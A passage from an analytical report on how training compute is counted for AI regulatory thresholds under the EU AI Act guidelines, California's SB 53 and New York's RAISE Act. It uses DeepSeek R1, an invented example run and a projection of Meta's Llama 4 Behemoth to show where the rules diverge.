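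R1-Zero falls between these categories because DeepSeek trained R1 on its answers but did not reuse its weights. The nearest rule is the exemption for training a parent model used in distillation, which applies even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model. If this exemption applies, DeepSeek would count the compute R1-Zero used to write the examples but not the compute for the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. DeepSeek could treat the checkpoint that wrote the 600,000 solutions the same way. But the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and R1-Zero's training clearly contributed to R1's.

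The difference is at most about 4% of R1's total. It would matter much more for a developer that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. That developer could train a specialist model by reinforcement learning, have it generate a few hundred thousand solutions, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on them. If the exemption applies, nearly half of the compute would not count toward the total. The Commission could prevent this by stating that the exemption does not cover checkpoints trained from the same pre-training run.

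### Merged and assembled models

Developers can also combine the weights of several models into one. The simplest method is to average checkpoints from a single run, which often makes the result more reliable. Averaging adds almost nothing to the training compute, since the total for each checkpoint already includes the compute used to reach the earlier ones.

Another method is to train copies of one base model on different subjects and then average them. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the extra training of each copy. With V3's base model and two specialists that each took as much compute as R1's whole development, the total would be

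3.9 × 10²⁴ + 2 × (2.0 × 10²³) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

whereas adding up the two specialists' full totals would count the base twice and give 8.2 × 10²⁴. The European Commission says that the compute used to train the combined weights should be included. It does not mention shared bases, but counting the same operations twice would make little sense.

Erben and colleagues take a different view of models assembled from separately trained parts. They imagine a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The total is 10²⁶ FLOP, but they propose using the largest single figure, 10²⁵, because they expect the combined model to draw on abilities the parts already have and gain few new ones.

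This proposal is hard to defend, and the Commission's text suggests using the sum instead. Training updated all ten sets of weights, and all of them are in the final model, so the study's own main rule would include them. The study also adds up the compute of separate image and text models when a developer fuses them. If each of the ten had taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, taking the maximum would put the assembled model below the EU's threshold, even though its parts together took nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a company could hide compute this way and say regulators should reconsider if anyone does.

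If a system instead keeps its models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, no weights change, so the study would not add the models' compute together.

### When another company does the training

The one-model rule covers only work by or for the original developer. If a different company modifies a model, the European Commission's indicator that the company is responsible for the result is that the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative to the original compute because processing a given amount of extra data takes more compute with a larger model.

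If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. If a company passes the one-third limit when modifying a model that poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the company has to notify the Commission. Its documentation needs to cover only the modification.

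Who counts as the modifier is not always obvious. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model online without giving them the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the original developer could remain responsible in such cases.

If another company had made R1 from V3's published weights, it would not have become responsible for R1 under this test. R1's development took at most 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold, a third of V3's pre-training compute, is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even Erdil's estimate is below that threshold. The Commission ultimately wants to know whether a modification significantly changed the model's abilities or risks, and a compute ratio would have missed one of the most important modifications anyone had made to an open model.

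The rule also appears to leave a gap just above the threshold. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the first company's model is below the threshold and the second company's addition is only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third limit. However, the one-third limit is only indicative, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds.

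### Growing a model past the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a single developer might exploit a rule that ignores later training. The developer has a model just below the compute threshold and wants a stronger one. Training from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer continues training the old model on general data. The extra compute is below the threshold, but the total is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos had in mind a 2023 US executive order, now defunct, that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. In the EU, the word "cumulative" closes this loophole.

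They did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute and Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama when they wrote. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when its compute exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or added up over several.

The figure comes from published experiments on how a language model's loss falls as training compute rises. Random variation in the loss was about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos took 2% as the smallest improvement they could be confident was real. In those experiments, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The extra compute needed for a 2% improvement is therefore

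0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

which they rounded up.

This is a sensible way to detect pre-training under another name, but it does not work for reinforcement learning, because the calculation concerns loss on ordinary text, which R1's training did not aim to reduce. R1 would have been exempt because its training used about 1% of the base model's operations and 5.5% of its chip time. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some kinds of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model using 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

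Exempting extra training below 15% also creates a jump in the total. A model pre-trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could receive another 14% and reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ without counting as above 10²⁶. If the extra training were slightly more than 15%, all of it would count. The EU's approach of adding everything is simpler and avoids this jump, but it requires more record-keeping.

### How much training compute now goes to reinforcement learning

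According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. That pace cannot last because, starting from R1's 1%, reasoning training would match pre-training after two tenfold increases, or 6 to 10 months, and could then grow only as fast as developers' overall computing budgets. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with pre-training.

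The leading American developers do not publish how they split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the best recent evidence on how the split should change with scale comes from small models. Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to play chess. They pre-trained them on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. To find the best split, they stopped pre-training at different points and used the rest of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning.

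With small budgets, it was best to spend nearly all the compute on pre-training, because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and so has little to learn from. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text partly matched this pattern, in that longer pre-training made later reinforcement learning more effective.

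The rising share applies when success means solving a puzzle at the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped much less, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. The largest pre-training budget in the main comparison was also only 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the EU's threshold. The experiment supports the expectation that the share will rise as budgets grow, but the 32% is not a reliable estimate of the share in a frontier model.

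Some of that compute produces no learning, because when all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same score and every advantage is zero. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts. They sampled until they found one correct solution to each problem, then gave the model the opening part of that solution and trained it to complete the rest. This method reached the same score as the best alternative with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions.

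The failed attempts still count toward the total, just as discarded synthetic data does. Setlur and colleagues suggest that developers could also take solutions from earlier training runs or other models. They would then be reusing text rather than weights, so the rules for synthetic data would apply.

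## One example run totalled under five sets of rules

Developing one model can involve sparse layers, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and abandoned experiments. Developers rarely publish enough detail to break down the compute for such a run, so this section uses an invented example.

The developer pre-trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Part of the data is private text written for this purpose by a larger model from the same company, which has 100 billion active parameters. The larger model generated 8 trillion tokens, including those the developer threw away. After pre-training, the smaller model generates 3 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on all of them without a reference model. The developer saves memory during pre-training by repeating every forward pass. It also trained and dropped some other versions of the model.

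The table shows this run's total under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, Erben and colleagues' study, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines and Casper and colleagues' proposal. All figures are invented and in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU's threshold is 10 and California's is 100.

| Activity | Calculation | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | California | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
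|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 60 billion × 20 trillion | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 60 billion × 3 trillion | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 8 trillion | – | – | – | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Recomputation | 2 × 60 billion × 20 trillion | – | – | – | – | 2.4 |
| Discarded branches | Assumed | – | – | – | – | 1.5 |
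| Training the teacher | Assumed | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| **Total** | | **8.64** | **8.64** | **8.64** | **10.24** | **34.14** |

The same model's training compute is 14% below 10²⁵ FLOP under three sets of rules, 2% above it under the Commission's, and more than three times that figure under the broadest. The teacher model's own training makes up 59% of the broadest total.

### What the totals assume

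The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data, teachers or rollouts. The table includes the compute for generating rollouts because the model could not have trained without them. Counting only the parameter updates would lower the total to 8.3 × 10²⁴. The table leaves out the compute for generating synthetic data, but the Forum's reasoning could support including it. The brief excludes discarded branches because their information is not explicitly part of the final model, whereas the information in synthetic data does end up there. Including that compute would raise the Forum's total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, the same as the Commission's.

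Erben and colleagues address every row, so filling in their column takes only one assumption, that the student learned from the teacher's text and not from its probabilities for each token. They take the geometric mean of the architecture count and a hardware count, but the table shows only the architecture count. If the hardware count were 1.4 times as high, the average gap they found between the methods, it would be 1.21 × 10²⁵ and the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10²⁵. That would change the total by as much as the whole dispute over synthetic data does. Reinforcement learning is 17% of this run, and if the developer left it out under their 20% allowance for minor techniques, the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁴.

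California's law lists the original training run and later training, and has no rule for the other rows. The table leaves out the compute another model used to write data, on the assumption that it is not part of "the original training run". Recomputation is harder to exclude, because the chips perform it during the run and the law has no exemption for it. Including it raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The ambiguity doesn't affect the outcome for this model, because all six rows together come to only a third of the law's 10²⁶ threshold.

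The total in the Commission's column holds only if the data stays private and the abandoned versions contributed nothing beyond what the researchers learned from them. The teacher's training compute is exempt if the teacher is a "parent model" used in distillation. The guidelines do not define distillation, and some engineers use the word only for learning from a teacher's probabilities. Under that narrower definition, the exemption would not apply, and the total could reach 3.0 × 10²⁵ under the general rule that all compute contributing to capabilities counts.

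The total under Casper and colleagues' rules assumes that the teacher model was never openly released and that no row covers only work to reduce risks to society.

### How close the run is to the EU's line

The Commission's 30% margin is much wider than the distance between this model and the threshold. If a developer reports 1.02 × 10²⁵, the true total could be from 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.33 × 10²⁵. If the true total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, any report between 7.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.46 × 10²⁵ is within the margin.

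The narrow total of 8.6 × 10²⁴ falls inside that range. A developer could not use the range to justify deliberately leaving out synthetic data, because the estimate must reflect the developer's best judgement. But an honest mistake of the same size would be acceptable, and it would put the model on the other side of the threshold.

Small changes to the run would also bring the total just under 10²⁵. The developer could either pre-train on 19.3 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion or publish 1.3 trillion of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens, since the Commission exempts the compute used to generate public data. Neither change would make the model noticeably less capable.

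### The American laws

The 10²⁶ figure entered American rules through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", until the department set its own conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above that level at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number and the phrase remain in state law.

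California's legislature first tried to use them in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether a law should be based on cost and compute or on a system's actual risks. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost tests.

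SB 53 adds up the compute for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. This closes the fine-tuning loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos found in the executive order.

The law also covers developers before they have a finished model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that starts a run planned for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is covered from the first day. The plan has to include later training, so if a developer intends from the start to use 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, its planned total already exceeds the threshold.

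A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer by doing so. The fine-tuned model may qualify as a frontier model because the original run counts, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". If a company uses 10²³ operations to fine-tune a downloaded model, that compute is far below the 10²⁶ threshold.

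The law gives no method for estimating compute and no margin of error. It doesn't require developers to tell the state their total or include it in the transparency report they must publish with each new frontier model. A company just below the threshold can therefore decide for itself that it is not covered, and the public would have no figures to check.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a cost test and a clause on distillation. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)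 Act*, repealed and replaced the first text. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), use California's compute threshold and counting rule almost word for word. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York, first text | New York, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and compute cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
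| Later training | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Distilled models | No special rule | Covered if the teacher is covered and the student's compute cost is above $5 million | No special rule |
| Developer covered during its first such run | Yes, if it intends to pass the threshold | No | Yes, if it intends to pass the threshold |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
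| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

(California and the amended New York law shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.)

Unlike California's law, the amended New York law requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement must contain ownership and contact details and "all the information required by the office", so the office could apparently ask for compute figures.

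By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Any change would take effect only if the legislature adopted it.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has proposed for large developers, would not settle which models are covered. At 8.6 × 10²⁴, the invented model would still fall outside California's law, while the EU would presume it poses a systemic risk. California would also have to specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

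### Whether Congress has overridden the states

A federal law could replace both state thresholds. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

Several proposals would do so. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes H.R. 9925, a House bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

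*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) mentions dozens of AI bills before both chambers, including these. As far as public reporting shows, Congress had not passed a frontier-AI statute or overridden the state laws by early December 2026.

### The case for counting broadly

Casper and colleagues start from the warning that a measurement stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers can move compute into any activity the count leaves out. If the developer in the invented run doubled its synthetic data to 16 trillion tokens, its total would stay at 8.6 × 10²⁴ under the narrow rules but rise to 1.18 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's.

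Erben and colleagues concede much of this. They write that every definition creates an incentive to design systems that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose, though they still prefer to decide technique by technique.

The argument for broad counting is better for some rows of the table than for others, and it is good for discarded branches when the developer trains several versions and keeps the best. The Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because they were needed for the selection. Choosing the best of five branches is also selection, yet both the Forum and Erben et al. would count only the branch that was kept. The Commission's exemption for exploratory research covers compute that helps only through what people learn from it, which doesn't clearly describe training several branches to pick one.

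The argument for counting recomputation is weak. Recomputation adds nothing to the model, and counting it would make the total depend on how much memory the developer's chips had. Casper and colleagues object to leaving it out, and they would also count multiplications by zero, which occur when a model switches off some of its connections during training, if the hardware performs them. A developer could then lower its total by buying chips that skip zeros.

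### Burden and comparability

A narrow count is easier to produce. Erben and colleagues note that companies' internal compute estimates probably have less documentation than a regulator would require, and that monitoring each extra activity adds cost. They also worry that thresholds encourage developers to use techniques that save compute and discourage research into compute-intensive ones that might prove useful later.

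Narrow totals are also easier to compare. Suppose another company trains an identical model on identical text but generates the text with an openly available model of the same size as the teacher. Casper and colleagues exempt the training of existing open models, so the total drops from 3.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁵, even though the two models have the same abilities and risks. Casper and colleagues have practical reasons for the exemption: records for open models are often poor, and anyone can use those models anyway. But the resulting total reflects a company's spending more closely than it reflects what the model can do.

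A broad total of 3.4 × 10²⁵ also doesn't show that the EU's threshold should cover this model. Legislators chose 10²⁵ when nearly all training compute went to pre-training. A rule that counts several times as much compute for the same model needs a higher threshold to cover the same models. Casper and colleagues take no position on where any threshold should be. Erben and colleagues think the EU's current threshold covers too many models. Even with their narrow count, they would raise it to 10²⁶, which is higher than all five totals in the table.

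Developers also need to know the rules in advance. Casper and colleagues recommend revising standards every three or six months, but a large training run usually takes two to four months, so a company could start a run under one definition and finish under another. Erben and colleagues, who also want thresholds reviewed twice a year, warn that changing the definition between the start of training and release could disrupt a developer's plans. Applying the definition in force when a run starts would mostly solve this problem.

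### Safety work

If safety work counted toward a threshold, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less of it. None of the three proposals that address testing would count testing, but proposals differ on whether to count training meant to make a model safer.

Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if it does not also make the model more capable. They would also exempt work such as filtering images of child sexual abuse out of the data. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check, because companies sometimes present capability research as safety research. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, arguing that it is hard to separate from capability training and that safety techniques can improve a model's abilities.

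The amounts at stake favour Erben and colleagues. Suppose the developer in the example ran a filter with a billion parameters over all 20 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of refusals to criminal requests:

2 × (1 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) + 6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is 0.4% of the Commission's total, usually too little to discourage anyone. A developer could use the exemption to exclude far more compute by stretching the definition of safety training. Labelling a quarter of the reinforcement learning as safety training would remove 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the model's total below 10²⁵ FLOP.

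### Itemized reports

Casper and colleagues also propose that developers submit an itemized report, as companies do in financial accounting. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and give the final figure. The developer would also explain any estimates, any use of open resources and any claim that the activity only reduced risk.

This proposal is useful even to a regulator that prefers a narrow count. Anyone can work out the total under all five sets of rules from the six rows of the table. A regulator could apply its threshold to the narrow sum and still see that the developer had used 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on synthetic data, or that the model had learned from a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If developers began moving compute into rows that don't count, the regulator would see it in the reports and could change the rule. The European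 Commission already expects developers to document their method and assumptions, so the added work would mostly be keeping the activities separate.

The main drawback is that the rows reveal confidential information: the size of the teacher, the amount of synthetic data and the share of reinforcement learning, all of which competitors would like to know. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the security risk of giving regulators such information. The report also relies on the developer's honesty, because a developer that wants to hide an entire activity will not list it.

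### A separate cost threshold

A second trigger based on money could cover what an operation count misses, such as text written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute to produce. A cost threshold alone could miss text generated by a model, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules. Each measure would also serve as a check on the other if a developer made a mistake or lied.

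SB 1047 and New York's first text, by contrast, covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost test could only remove models from the law. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers cost about $140 million. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed, the same operations would cost about $70 million, and a model just above the compute threshold would have fallen outside both bills. Chips also get cheaper over time, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs.

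The distillation clause in New York's first text made better use of cost. It covered a student model if the teacher was a frontier model and the student's compute cost more than $5 million. A small model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would have stayed outside the law, which avoids the main problem with the proposal by Casper and colleagues. Pre-training the invented model would cost about $10 million at the same prices, so the clause could have covered it if its teacher were a frontier model. The teacher in the example, at 2 × 10²⁵, is too small to qualify.

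The clause applied only if the student had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. The state would therefore have had to compare the two models' abilities, and a compute threshold is supposed to make that kind of test unnecessary.

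## Llama 4 Behemoth: projecting the total of a run still in progress

While a model is still training, part of its total training compute is planned but not yet used. Outsiders got a rare chance to estimate such a total on 5 April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and described a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, that was "still training".

The published figures imply about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, about five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. Meta reportedly finished the training but never released the model or its final figures, so nobody outside the company can check how accurate that projection was.

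### Meta's figures

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion. Pre-training ran in 8-bit format on 32,000 chips, each achieving 390 trillion operations a second. The "overall data mixture for training" held more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. With the usual formula, that gives

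6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the cluster's daily output was

32,000 × (390 × 10¹²) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that rate, pre-training takes 48 days of uninterrupted computing. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after a little over nine days, when the model has processed about 5.8 trillion tokens.

Behemoth's speed of 390 trillion operations a second per chip is believable, since Meta reached about 400 trillion with Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit format and DeepSeek reached 385 trillion with V3 in 8-bit format. Meta doesn't say which chip it used for Behemoth. If it was the H100, 390 trillion is 39% of the 16-bit peak but only 20% of the 8-bit peak, and switching to 8 bits made training no faster per chip than it was for Llama 3.1.

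We cannot use these figures to check the first count, because a hardware count needs a duration and Meta gave neither a start date nor the chip-hours. The 48-day figure comes from dividing one result by the other, so any error in the token figure also affects it.

### The projection formula

A developer with access to the logs can do better than an outsider, because it knows how much of the run is over:

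projected final compute = compute spent so far + 6 × N × tokens remaining + planned post-training + generation still to come

N is the number of active parameters. The compute spent so far includes the compute used to generate synthetic data before the run and, if the run started from existing weights, to train those weights. The last term is the compute for synthetic data that the developer has yet to generate. Rollouts belong under post-training, and counting them as synthetic data too would inflate the total.

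Suppose Meta had made this calculation after 15 trillion tokens, with another 15 trillion to go. Suppose also that it planned reinforcement learning with 1 trillion tokens of rollouts and no reference model, at 8 operations per parameter per token, and no further synthetic data. In units of 10²⁵ FLOP, the projection would be

2.59 + 2.59 + 0.23 + 0 ≈ 5.4

Every day, about 620 billion tokens move from the second term to the first. The sum stays the same as long as the plan does. If the projected total drifts from week to week without a change of plan, the formula is missing something, such as the compute used for attention over long texts.

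The total compute of a training run depends on the model's parameters and tokens, however fast the chips run, while the date it crosses a threshold depends on the compute spent so far and the daily rate. For a run as large as Behemoth, the length of the remaining plan hardly affects that date. The model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the tenth day of training whether Meta intended to stop at 30 trillion tokens or 60 trillion.

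### Did Behemoth train on 30 trillion tokens?

The weakest assumption in the projection is that the 30 trillion tokens apply to Behemoth. Meta gives that figure for the Llama 4 mixture as a whole, but the models in the family trained on different amounts. *Llama 4* (2025), an issue of the AI newsletter Interconnects, puts Scout at about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick at about 22 trillion.

The research firm SemiAnalysis suspected a much higher number. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote that they believed Behemoth needed "substantially more tokens" than Llama 3's 15 trillion. The passage saying how many more is garbled, but it most plausibly means three to four times as many.

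| Tokens | Basis | Pre-training (FLOP) | Days at the reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion | Same as Maverick | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35 |
| 30 trillion | Meta's overall mixture | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 48 |
| 40 trillion | Same as Scout | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| 45 to 60 trillion | Patel and colleagues' belief | 7.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 72 to 96 |

All of these are far above the EU's threshold, and the highest is also above California's. Meta says the training mixture is "more than double" that of Llama 3, which had 15.6 trillion tokens, so Behemoth's mixture should have at least 31.2 trillion tokens and its total training compute should be at least 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

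The other assumptions matter less. The formula leaves out attention, and outsiders can't correct for this because Meta did not publish the model's width or context length. The speed of 390 trillion operations per second per chip may come from a good day instead of being an average. If the chips were idle 8% of the time, as they may have been during Llama 3.1's training, the run would take 52 days instead of 48.

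### How far the run had got

An outsider also has to guess the first term of the formula, the compute already used. Meta's account of how it trained Maverick helps set a minimum. Maverick learned partly from the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to possible next tokens. For most of Maverick's training data, Meta took these probabilities from the forward passes that Behemoth was already making for its own training. Meta calls this codistillation. If Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens with little repetition, Behemoth must have processed more than 11 trillion of them by the time Maverick was ready. That is at least 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 18 days of computing.

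Behemoth had almost certainly passed 10²⁵ FLOP before Meta announced it. It may have been much further along, because the announcement describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Behemoth in the past tense and reports its benchmark scores. "Still training" could have meant either that pre-training was continuing or that Meta was working on later stages.

Codistillation also complicates the total for Maverick. Training a model with 17 billion active parameters on 22 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Forward passes through Behemoth for the same tokens take 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the developer has to count a teacher's forward passes toward the student, as the European Commission's general rule suggests, Maverick's total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. It is unclear whether the rule still applies when the teacher needed those passes for its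 own training. A company that trains two models together would have to resolve this before projecting the smaller model's total.

### Delayed, finished and never released

*Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta postponed Behemoth first until June and then until "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

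In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. According to the report, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, teams stopped testing Behemoth after Meta set up a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in an article reprinted as BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, that the company would keep releasing open models but had not "released everything we've developed historically".

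Meta then released no language models for about a year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Next Web (2026) still described Behemoth as postponed in April 2026. That month Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, which Fortune (2026) describes as competitive with the leading models on many tasks but not ahead of them in every area.

Meta appears to have finished Behemoth and shelved it, though the claim that it finished rests on the Times's unnamed sources. It is hard to infer much about compute from the delays, because engineers who spend three months trying to improve a model may be running small experiments or training it around the clock. If the whole cluster had kept training Behemoth from the announcement until mid-July, it would have added about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the projected total for pre-training, but it would have added nothing if it had stopped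 in April.

### What makes a projection miss

The table takes the 30-trillion-token projection for Behemoth as a baseline and changes one thing at a time. The changes are invented.

| Change | Part of the formula | Total (FLOP) | Day it passes 10²⁵ | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 | 48 |
| Run extended to 40 trillion tokens | Tokens remaining | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 | 64 |
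| Run stopped at 22 trillion tokens | Tokens remaining | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 | 35 |
| Late in the run, the team returns to an old checkpoint and repeats 2 trillion tokens | Compute spent so far | 5.2 × 10²⁵, or 5.5 × 10²⁵ with the abandoned part | 9.3 | 51 |
| Active parameters raised by 10% at the halfway point | N | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 | 50 |
| Post-training worth 10% of pre-training added | Planned post-training | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 | 53 or later |
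| Faults idle the cluster 8% of the time | None, only the daily rate | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 10.1 | 52 |
| Number of chips doubled after day 5 | None, only the daily rate | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 | 27 |

The number of tokens causes the largest errors in the total, because a developer can stop a run early or extend it at any time. No such change would have brought Behemoth's total anywhere near 10²⁵, but 12% more tokens would take a run planned at 9 × 10²⁴ over that figure.

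#### Data and tokens

Patel and colleagues' account of what went wrong with Behemoth describes several examples of plans changing during a run. They are outsiders who write "we believe" before their main claims, and Meta has not confirmed their account. Still, the problems they describe are specific enough for us to work out how they would affect the formula's result.

Meta had been training on public collections of web pages and switched partway through to text from its own web crawler. According to Patel and colleagues, the new source was better in principle, but the team had trouble cleaning and deduplicating it, having never tested the process at that scale. The switch changes the number of training tokens if the new supply turns out to be smaller than planned, or if the team has to repeat part of the run with cleaner text. The compute per token stays the same in either case.

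Misleading test results can have the same effect. OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4.5 on its internal code, assuming the model had never seen it. Partway through the run, the researchers discovered that some of this code had been copied from public sources, so part of the model's apparent improvement at generalizing came from memorized training data. A developer that uses such a score to decide how long to train may extend a run that it should have stopped.

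#### Changes to the design

Changes to the model's design can affect the operations per token. Meta started training Behemoth with expert choice, in which each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores, and switched partway through to token choice, in which each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it. DeepSeek-V3 also uses token choice.

With T tokens in a batch, E experts and an average of K experts per token, each expert under expert choice picks K × T ÷ E tokens. Together the experts process K × T tokens, the same number as under token choice, so switching to token choice leaves the architecture count unchanged if K stays the same. But expert choice gives every expert the same amount of work, while token choice can overload popular experts and leave other chips idle. The switch can therefore lower the daily rate and delay the end of the run.

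Patel and colleagues say that developers usually have to finish training expert-choice models with a period of token choice, so Meta may have planned the switch from the start. Meta presumably did not expect the drop in performance that followed, which left the model noticeably worse than one trained with token choice throughout. A developer in that position must train for longer, return to an earlier checkpoint or give up.

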